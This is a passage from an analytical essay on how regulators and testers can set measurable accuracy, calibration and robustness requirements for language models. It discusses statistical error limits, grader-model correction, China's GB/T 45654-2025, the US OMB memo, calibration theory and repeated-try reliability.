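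NIST followed its draft in February with AI 800-3, a report on statistical models. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on a fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions). Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without any clear difference in generalised accuracy.

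An error limit for a real use applies to generalised accuracy, because a clinic's records will differ from those in the test. The report recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, where they often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. Mixed models need extra assumptions, however, and I would be wary of relying on those assumptions when a test has found almost no errors.

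In August NIST also released a draft of AI 200-2, a framework to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on general tests. Comments are due by 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The NIST guidelines on benchmarks are voluntary, and NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret results, so a regulator still has to set the error limit.

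### When another model does the grading

Checking 3,000 summaries by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model grade them. The grader also makes mistakes, and when real errors in the summaries are rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber them.

Suppose a grader catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct answers. If the true error rate is 0.1%, 100,000 answers contain 100 errors. The grader catches 95 of them and also flags 1,998 correct answers. The measured error rate is therefore about 2.1%, or 21 times the true rate, and more than 95% of the flags are false alarms.

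If we know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, we can correct for them:

> True error rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (2.093% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%), or 0.1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. People estimate the grader's two rates by labelling a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. In simulations with a mediocre grader, intervals based on its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

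The correction becomes unstable when the catch rate is close to the false-flag rate, because it divides by the difference between them. In an example from Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. One grader was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's answers, with a difference of only 0.09 between the two rates. When Fiedler applied the same grader error rates to both models, the corrected result put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

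Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the grader separately on each model and reporting the difference between its two rates, with a confidence interval. If that interval includes or nearly includes zero, the tester shouldn't rely on the correction.

Even an excellent grader, such as the one in our example with a difference of 0.93, may not be enough for rare errors. If its false-flag rate of 2% comes from 1,000 correct answers that people checked, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. This uncertainty is many times larger than the 0.1% limit.

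*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that takes such uncertainty into account. It converts the error limit into a limit on the share of answers that the grader flags as wrong, then lowers that limit to allow for what the tester doesn't know about the grader. By its formula, a model in this example with 100,000 graded answers passes only if the grader flags fewer than about 1.4% of them. But the grader would flag about 2% of a perfect model's answers, so even that model would almost certainly fail. The paper's own illustration uses an error limit of 25%, where the method can work well.

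A formula from Lee and colleagues shows when a grader is worth using. A tester with a fixed number of human labels can use them either to measure the grader's accuracy or to check the model's answers directly. If the grader is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, and the model's true error rate is 0.1%, the grader has to be right about 99.9% of the time before measuring it gives a more precise result than checking the answers directly. As a rough rule for rare errors, the grader has to make mistakes less often than the model it grades. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, similarly found that large numbers of noisy grades could not replace even a modest number of human ones.

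A better way to use the grader here is to have people check every answer it flags. Suppose the model's true error rate is 0.05% and it answers 100,000 independent test cases. The grader flags about 2,050 answers, and people remove the false alarms and confirm about 48 errors. Allowing for chance and for a catch rate of 95%, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 0.065%, so the model passes. It would still pass if the grader caught only 80% of errors. This method takes fewer human checks than the 3,000 needed for a manual test that allows no errors, which a model this good would fail 78% of the time.

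The method still requires 100,000 suitable cases and a reliable estimate of the catch rate. The tester can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. A grader built on the same model as the product could miss the same errors that the product makes. To look for such errors, people should also check a random sample of the answers that the grader did not flag.

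## Setting requirements on the model itself when no use is known

Some uses of a general-purpose model will never get their own error limit or test, because the product is too small to attract one or because people ask a chatbot directly. To protect people in these cases, a regulator has to set requirements on the model itself.

One option is a model floor, a minimum that every model must reach. Floors suit faults that are bad in any use, such as inciting violence. They suit accuracy much less well, because nobody can say what level is enough without knowing the use. The European Parliament's abandoned Article 28b had this weakness. Another option is to accept that the model will make mistakes, but require it to give confidence estimates reliable enough for each user to decide when to act on an answer.

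### China's 90% floor

The clearest example of a numerical minimum is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard better known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the official filing and registration of AI services. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the many organisations that helped draft it.

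The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to contain none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which the standard lists as risks of services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information.

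The standard sets no numerical requirement for accuracy in general. Providers must take "technical measures" to reduce errors and bring the output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The assessor checks the technical documents for these measures but doesn't have to test whether they work.

Appendix B, which gives reference methods for the assessment, contains three tests of what the model produces:

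| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The two refusal tests work well together. A model that answered everything would fail the second test, while a model that refused everything would produce no risky content but would fail the last test, which includes ordinary questions about Chinese history, culture, gender and health.

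Passing the first test shows fairly little. Allowing for chance, a model with exactly 900 clean answers out of 1,000 could have a true failure rate of nearly 12% on such questions. The result also doesn't estimate how often the model produces bad content in everyday use, because the questions are about the risks.

The 90% is also an average over very different faults. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000, 50 questions make up 2.5% of the total, so a model could fail every question on four such risks and still score about 90% if it passed all the others. If the bank has the minimum 20 questions on gross inaccuracy, a model that gets all of them grossly wrong loses one percentage point.

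A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, though 20 questions would be too few to check whether a model meets it. The test method also doesn't require questions the developer hasn't seen, even though the standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem but don't remove it.

A buyer also cannot treat the score as a rough measure of truthfulness. One of the listed risks is "harming the national image", so an accurate answer about an embarrassing event could count as a failure.

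### How far the Chinese standard is a rule on models

The standard formally regulates services. It defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, and a provider as anyone who offers such a service through a chat window, a programming interface or similar means. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

The 90% test applies to the model itself. A note defines "model-generated content" as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. A company therefore can't pass by adding a good filter to a bad model, although the filter might protect users as well as a better model would.

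The standard sets a minimum requirement for models that reach the public. A firm that builds a public app on another company's model also counts as a service provider, so it is responsible for a result that depends largely on how the other company trained the model. The standard does not seem to cover a model that a hospital uses only internally. It also does not seem to cover a model whose developer publishes the weights without running a service, at least until somebody else offers one.

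The standard does require services for purposes such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance to have protective measures that match the risk, but it sets no accuracy level for them either.

### The American principle without a threshold

The US government sets a different kind of minimum requirement for the language models it buys. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Memorandum M-26-04, 2025) carries out the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order's "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A second principle requires ideological neutrality.

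Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and some benchmark scores
- resources that help people use the model properly, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

If the planned use calls for more, an agency can also request details of any training that affects factual accuracy and the instructions for how the model should respond when information is incomplete. It can ask for honesty or accuracy scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. OMB tells agencies that, where practicable, they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

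The memo doesn't require any of these scores to reach a particular level. It doesn't explain why, but its scope suggests a reason. It applies to any language model an agency buys, for any use, except national security systems and models under free open-source licences. One threshold would be too strict for drafting emails and too lenient for deciding benefit claims. In addition, many vendors are resellers, so what they can show depends on how far the original developer cooperates.

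The lack of a threshold makes the principle hard to enforce. Under the memo, agencies should make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But every language model sometimes makes false statements, and the memo doesn't specify how many amount to a violation. A vendor could meet the minimum by providing a model card, even one that reports poor scores. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to modify only "to the extent practicable".

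Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the memo as expiring on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

### What an accuracy floor would have done

One option when no use is known is to require a certain score on a broad test of knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score.

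Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Even requiring only more right answers than wrong ones would therefore have excluded 33 of them in November 2025, including many that people were using without trouble for other work. By late 2026 the best score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 67, even though the new version had dropped the questions that had become too easy. A minimum score that was very demanding in 2025 could therefore have been trivial for the best models a year later.

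Requiring a minimum share of right answers would have had a worse problem, because a model can get more questions right and also give more wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku only 16%. Of the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81%, compared with 26% for Haiku, so GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all the questions and Haiku on about 22%. GPT-5 would have met a 30% minimum and Haiku would not, even though GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

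Haiku did better because it more often declined to answer when it didn't have the answer. This ability, called abstention, is useful in almost any job that involves facts, so requiring it of every model is more promising than requiring a fixed level of accuracy.

### Two users and one model

Suppose that a user gains *b* by acting on a right answer and loses *c* by acting on a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive only if:

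> Confidence > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a wrong answer harms a quiz writer as much as a right one helps her, so *b* and *c* are both 1. She should use any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. If a pharmacist also gains 1 from a right answer but loses 99 from a wrong one, he should act only on answers that are more than 99% likely to be right.

Suppose both use a model that is right 90% of the time and gives no confidence estimates. If they act on every answer, the quiz writer gains an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per answer. The pharmacist averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 99 = −9, so he would do better to ignore the model.

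A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a calibrated version of the model is still right on 900 questions out of 1,000, but gives 99.5% confidence on 800 answers and 52% on the other 200. The quiz writer uses all of them, as before. The pharmacist uses only the 800, of which 796 are right and four are wrong, and gains 400 in total.

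| Average result per question | Quiz writer | Pharmacist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on every answer | +0.8 | −9 |
| Ignores the model | 0 | 0 |
| Acts when calibrated confidence is high enough | +0.8 | +0.4 |

Calibration is attractive as a requirement on the model mainly because it doesn't require the provider to know about either user or to make the model more accurate.

However, the pharmacist depends on very small differences in confidence. If the answers marked 99.5% were really right 98% of the time, he would lose an average of 1 per answer he acted on, while the quiz writer would hardly notice. Calibration therefore has to be best where confidence is highest, and proving that it is takes large samples, as it does for any strict error limit.

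### What the theory proves and assumes

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster who doesn't know what users will do with the forecasts. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain, and a user with unknown preferences takes whatever action would be best if that probability were correct. The paper proves that if the forecasts are calibrated, every such user does, on average over many days, at least about as well as someone who knew only how often it rains overall.

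Optimising a single score doesn't give this guarantee. A forecaster can do well on the commonly used Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't), and still serve some users badly. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose U-calibration, which measures how far a forecaster falls behind the simple average under the least favourable of all bounded scores that reward honest probabilities. Every user is protected if and only if this value is low. Ordinary calibration also protects every user, but it is harder to achieve and not strictly necessary.

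If the pharmacist knew only that the model was right 90% of the time, he would never act on it and would get zero. The theorem guarantees that he won't do much worse than that, but it doesn't guarantee the gain of 0.4. It also assumes that his losses are bounded, that he takes the stated confidence at face value and that he makes the best choice given that confidence, which real users may not do.

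Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, prove a stronger result from a stronger condition. In one of their examples, a program predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. The same prediction could help to decide whether the person may go for a walk or work in a nursing home, where a mistake would do much more harm. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that can serve both decisions, and others that nobody has thought of yet. Once a user knows how harmful each kind of mistake would be, a simple adjustment to the predictions does nearly as well, by that measure, as the best rule in a chosen set, without any more data.

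The condition is multicalibration, which means that the predictions must be calibrated within each of many groups of cases as well as overall. Gopalan and colleagues call calibration alone "a very weak property". Their theorem covers convex losses, which roughly means that each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the last one. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that also covers non-convex losses. That version needs only ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy, which *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) explains as having no systematic bias in any of the chosen groups.

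These theorems apply when the provider doesn't know how much each error will harm the user, but the provider of a general-purpose model also doesn't know what questions users will ask. Omniprediction assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data. U-calibration makes no assumption about where the cases come from, but it requires the forecasts to be calibrated on the cases the user meets. If a provider shows that its model is calibrated on exam questions, the pharmacist can conclude little from either theorem about the model's forecasts on drug doses.

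### Scoring answers against a stated target

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests also train them to bluff.

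"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. On average, a model then scores higher by answering than by abstaining only if its chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. The 50% target fits how much a wrong answer matters to the quiz writer, and the 99% target fits how much it matters to the pharmacist.

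Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. Stating the target avoids having to agree on a single penalty. A regulator could set a minimum requirement by asking the same questions at several targets and checking that the share of correct answers, among those the model gives, at least matches each target. A product maker could then choose the target for its own use.

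Training one model to follow different confidence targets has been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces an earlier failure to a detail of the training method. The model tries each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that question. The usual method also divides each attempt's difference from the average by the spread of the scores. If a set of attempts contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division gives a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the model can't learn from that set that a 90% target calls for more caution than a 50% one.

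He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the scores for the highest targets, where huge penalties would otherwise dominate the training. Raising the target from 10% to 90% then made a small model decline about 49% of questions, up from about 19%, and raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Its general ability barely fell. But 81% is well short of the 90% target, and they tested no target above 95%, so there is no evidence yet that the method would meet the pharmacist's requirement.

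A model can instead state its confidence as a number and leave the decision to the user. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a version of the target-based score over all targets from 0% to 100%, treated as equally likely, gives something very similar to the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable summary for a mixed group of users, but the pharmacist shouldn't rely on it, because only 1% of those targets are as strict as his.

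### How well calibrated the models are

The best models have become much better at declining questions they would get wrong. On the current version of Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong. It declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 give a wrong answer on 4% of the questions they don't get right.

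Claude's result is worth 0.67 per question to the quiz writer, but the pharmacist would lose about 11 per question if he acted on every answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the test's instructions are to answer only if confident, without specifying how confident, and a stated target of 99% might make Claude decline more often. Still, even the best general score available would be of no use to the pharmacist without a confidence for each answer.

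Evidence on stated confidence is more mixed, and most of it comes from slightly older models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. Someone who guessed at random and reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of about 0.19, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the study.

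*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average gaps of 12 to 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks about proofs. The other models tested did worse. The three differ much more on their highest-confidence answers, which matter most to a cautious user. On those answers, the gap was under one point for GPT-5.2, five for Claude and 12 for Gemini. A regulator who saw only the averages would miss this difference.

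A model's confidence can be much less reliable on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its stated chances averaged 61.7% on the 87 problems that counted, so a user who believed them would have expected about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine (10.3%).

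The model's ranking of the problems was more useful than its probabilities. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ranking to decide where to start, but the pharmacist would need more than a ranking to know whether an answer is over 99% likely to be correct. The result probably overstates how overconfident the model is in ordinary use, because forecasting whether an attempt will succeed is harder than judging a finished answer, and the model chose the problems itself.

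### Good calibration overall and bad calibration in one use

A model can be calibrated on average while being badly overconfident about one subject. Suppose it states 90% confidence on 1,000 answers, of which 800 are about office work and 200 are about medicines. If 760 of the office answers (95%) and 140 of the medicine answers (70%) are right, then 900 answers are right in total, and the model is calibrated overall despite being overconfident about medicines by 20 percentage points.

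For example, the larger model that He and colleagues trained fell short of the stated accuracy targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points over all the questions in eight benchmarks. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the average shortfall was 37 points. The overall average hides this because it mostly reflects the larger benchmarks.

A regulator should therefore require separate calibration results for each subject on a list, as multicalibration does. This helps with every listed subject, but somebody has to write the list before release, so it won't cover uses that nobody foresaw. The list also can't be very long, because each subject needs enough questions at each level of confidence.

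The product maker can also change the model's calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect the wording of the instructions. If a product maker tells the model to sound helpful and decisive, the provider's calibration results may no longer apply, so the product maker has to check calibration again in the finished product.

### Calibrated models that are no use

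A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated. Likewise, a model that is right 90% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by attaching 90% confidence to every answer. The pharmacist would rightly never act on its answers.

Abstention has the same weakness. A model that declined every question would never miss a confidence target, because it would give no wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would also have scored zero on their test and ranked fourth out of 36.

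A calibration requirement therefore also needs a measure of how often the model is confident enough to be useful. A provider could, for instance, publish the share of questions in each subject that its model answers at confidence targets of 50%, 90% and 99%. The calibrated model in the earlier example would answer all the questions at the first target and 80% at the other two, while the model that always states 90% would answer none at 99%. China's limit on refusing ordinary questions serves a similar purpose for content. How much usefulness the law should require is harder to decide, because a model that answers only a tenth of medical questions may be a poor medical assistant but still write excellent meeting notes. It is probably enough for providers to publish the figures and let buyers compare them.

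### Long answers

Calibration is easiest to define for a question with one right answer, but people often ask for summaries, letters and reports. Suppose a summary of a patient's record contains 20 claims, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the summary has an 82% chance of containing no errors. To raise that to 99%, each claim would need about a 99.95% chance of being right.

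Kalai and colleagues suggest that their approach can treat a long answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but add that it would be natural to consider the number of errors. A confidence for each claim would be more useful, because a doctor reading a patient summary could check only the doses with low confidence. The tester would then have to check calibration separately for each kind of claim. Like any claim-level measure, this would still miss omissions. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, it contains no claim about the allergy that could be given a low confidence.

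## Stating a robustness requirement that can be tested

An error limit or a calibration result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Inputs change after release, such as when a nurse misspells a drug's name, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a customer tries to talk a chatbot into a refund. A robustness requirement limits how much worse the results may get when this happens, but a tester cannot measure compliance with "the model shall be robust".

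### Errors and attacks in Article 15

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act treats resistance to accidents as robustness and resistance to deliberate manipulation as cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both.

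Suppose a customer sends an insurer a blurred photo of a damaged car. Paragraph 4 applies if the blur is accidental, and paragraph 5 probably applies if the customer blurred the photo to make the software overestimate the damage. A tester can collect typical accidental blurs and estimate how often they cause errors, but this estimate will be poor for deliberate blurs, because a dishonest customer will look for the blur that works best.

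Several terms in Article 15 are too unclear to test. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much as possible. Read literally, paragraph 4 sets no limit, since a provider could nearly always add another safeguard. Nolte and colleagues conclude that "appropriate" robustness means "as resilient as possible", but that the provider may take into account the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements. The provider may also leave an acceptable risk. This reading is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

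Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle". "Consistently" could mean giving the same result when someone repeats a request, or performing as well in December as in January. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much performance varies over time, but add that the acceptable variation depends on the context. The Act doesn't define "lifecycle", so the duty may or may not cover development. In paragraph 5, "model flaws" could mean ordinary coding errors or any property of a model that an attacker can exploit.

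Article 15 doesn't cover a general-purpose model on its own, and Nolte and colleagues found nothing elsewhere in the Act that explicitly requires such a model to be resilient to accidental problems such as noisy or unfamiliar data.

### Filling in the blanks

A testable requirement turns the "robustness of what" of Tamponi and colleagues into a performance measure, and their "robustness to what" into a perturbation, which is a specified change to the inputs or conditions. Besides a tolerance, it also needs operating conditions. For the drug-dose summaries, the four entries could be:

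| Blank | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Performance measure | Share of summaries with a wrong dose |
| Perturbation | Up to three spelling mistakes per 100 words, copied from mistakes staff have really made |
| Operating conditions | English discharge letters of up to 30 pages, with a fixed model version, instructions and reasoning setting |
| Tolerance | At most 0.1% |

Put together, these make a sentence that a tester can act on:

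> At most 0.1% of the model's summaries of English discharge letters may contain a wrong dose when the letters are up to 30 pages long and contain up to three typical spelling mistakes per 100 words. This limit applies to the stated model version, instructions and reasoning setting.

The tolerance here is a limit on errors after the change. Researchers often use a ratio instead, dividing accuracy after the change by accuracy before it. This is convenient for comparing models but can be dangerous as a requirement. If accuracy on doses falls from 99.9% to 99.5%, the ratio is an excellent-looking 0.996, yet there are five times as many wrong doses. A model that is right half the time with or without spelling mistakes gets a perfect 1, as does the program that always answers "no cancer", because its answer never depends on the input.

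Individual decisions can also change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose spelling mistakes turn 20 correct decisions in 1,000 into wrong ones and 20 wrong decisions into correct ones. The error rate is unchanged, but 40 people get a different decision because of a typo. If the decision is about a job or a loan, the requirement should limit the share of decisions that change as well as the error rate.

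A robustness requirement needs a separate tolerance for each perturbation. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that models with similar leaderboard scores behaved very differently when testers removed images, changed the format of questions or added distractions. It averaged the results of five such tests into one robustness score, but a hospital whose records often lack images needs the result of the missing-image test.

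According to Tamponi and colleagues, the choice of which changes to test depends on the use case, the data and the model. The use case includes the task and the place where people will do it. The kind of data matters because a photo can be blurred and a text can be misspelt. The model matters because different designs have different weaknesses.

Two studies of software that detects disease in medical images used the same broad type of neural network and the same measure of how well it separates sick from healthy patients. The kidney cancer study tested its software against six methods of deliberately manipulating images, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis study trained its software on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both are robustness tests, but passing one would give a hospital almost no evidence that the software would pass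 the other.

The provider of a general-purpose model knows the model well, knows the data only in broad terms (text, images or sound), and often doesn't know the use case at all. This limits what the provider can test before release.

### What a provider can test before release

Some changes occur in nearly every use, so a provider can test for them without knowing its customers. Others can be identified only after someone has chosen a use.

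| Change | What the model provider can test | What depends on the use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | Several versions of each request | Whether the meaning stays the same: "cancel" and "terminate" are interchangeable in a chat but can differ in a contract |
| Typing errors | Common misspellings | Whether a slip turns one drug's name into another's |
| Other languages | The languages it claims to support | Local abbreviations and technical terms |
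| Long inputs | Facts placed at different points in a long text | Which facts matter, and where real documents put them |
| Repeated tries | The same request many times | How many tries in a row must succeed |
| New scanner | Little, without images from that scanner | The hospital's machines and procedures |
| Local law | Some countries, on a given date | Which law applies, and whether it has changed |
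| Hostile customers | General attempts to get around the model's rules | What a customer can gain, and what the system has the power to do |

The provider should therefore measure the first five and publish the results, but it usually can't set the tolerance for any of them. Even a common change may be irrelevant to a particular use. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a set of reporting guidelines for health economics research, lets researchers skip robustness tests when software supplies every input in a fixed form, as long as they explain why.

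A provider can easily miss a change that depends on the use, such as a change of scanner. Pathology foundation models convert images of tissue into numbers that other developers use to build diagnostic products. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) took the 50 images that each model treated as most similar to a given image and compared how strongly they shared its cancer type and its hospital. Cancer type had more influence than hospital in only one model. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises this work, the output of nine of the ten models could be used to predict the hospital with 93–99% accuracy.

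A pathology model can encode which hospital an image came from without causing harm, but a product built on it may mistake features linked to the hospital for signs of disease. If most of the cancer images in the product's training data came from one hospital, it may overdiagnose cancer there and miss it elsewhere. Testing for this fault requires images from many hospitals. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used PathoROB, a test set covering 34 medical centres.

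*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 40 kinds of perturbation to medical images, 28 of them specific to medicine. When answering questions about the images, the specialised medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old and fairly small model, so newer ones may well do better. But a provider that tested only general perturbations, such as blur, would have missed the 28 medical ones.

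### Specifications for each task

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical models and found that 31.4% came with no robustness tests. The most common evidence of robustness was similar performance on several datasets, which was reported for a third of the models. This evidence is weak because it is usually unclear how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% of the models had been tested on data from outside institutions.

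They propose a "robustness specification" for each task, listing the situations that matter most in practice. Their example for a chatbot that helps people choose over-the-counter medicines includes:

- conversations of up to 12 turns
- missing information about the patient
- drug interactions and dosage limits
- requests for prescription drugs, which it must refuse
- paraphrases and typing errors
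- off-topic requests and drugs that don't exist

The example for software that drafts reports on MRI scans covers images from the four largest scanner manufacturers and common imaging faults. It also covers paraphrases, typing errors and off-topic requests, which a model provider could test once for both products. Each product maker would have to add the remaining tests.

The proposal is a good way to choose perturbations, and it takes much less work than testing every change a researcher can invent. But its examples describe products as "extensively tested" without giving a performance measure or a tolerance. Xian and colleagues intend developers to turn each item into a few quantitative tests, which involves most of the difficult decisions. For drugs that don't exist, a requirement could be that the chatbot recommends a dose in at most one of 1,000 requests that use invented names resembling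 real ones.

### Ten tries in a row

Repeating a request is the simplest perturbation, because the input doesn't change. The answer may still change, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model is right 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 74%.

However, repeated attempts at the same request are rarely independent. Two hypothetical models could each be right 97% of the time, with one failing at random, at a 3% chance of error on every case, and the other always failing on the same 3% of cases.

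| | Fails at random | Always fails on the same cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One try is right | 97% | 97% |
| Ten tries at one case are all right | 74% | 97% |
| One try at each of ten different cases, all right | 74% | 74% |
| Error rate after a majority vote of three tries | 0.3% | 3% |

The 74% applies to both models for ten different patients, but for repeated runs of one patient's case it applies only to the model that errs at random. Running each case three times and taking the majority answer removes more than nine-tenths of that model's errors and none of the second model's. However, a product maker that discovers which cases the second model gets wrong can send them to a person, though until then the same patients may get a wrong dose at every visit.

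Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the correct way to calculate this, which is to find the chance of repeated success for each task and then average over the tasks. Raising the overall average to the tenth power gives 74% for both models, which is far too low for the second. They also warn that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error about a third of the correct size.

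### Humanity's First Exam

Real models are somewhere between the two invented ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The Google team ran every question six times on 18 models.

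The main score is the chance that a model answers each of the four questions in a family correctly four times out of four. The team estimated this from the six runs. For example, if a model gets a question right in five of the six runs, only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs exclude the failed one, so the question scores one-third. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

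The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the family score. Across all the models tested, family scores ranged from 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

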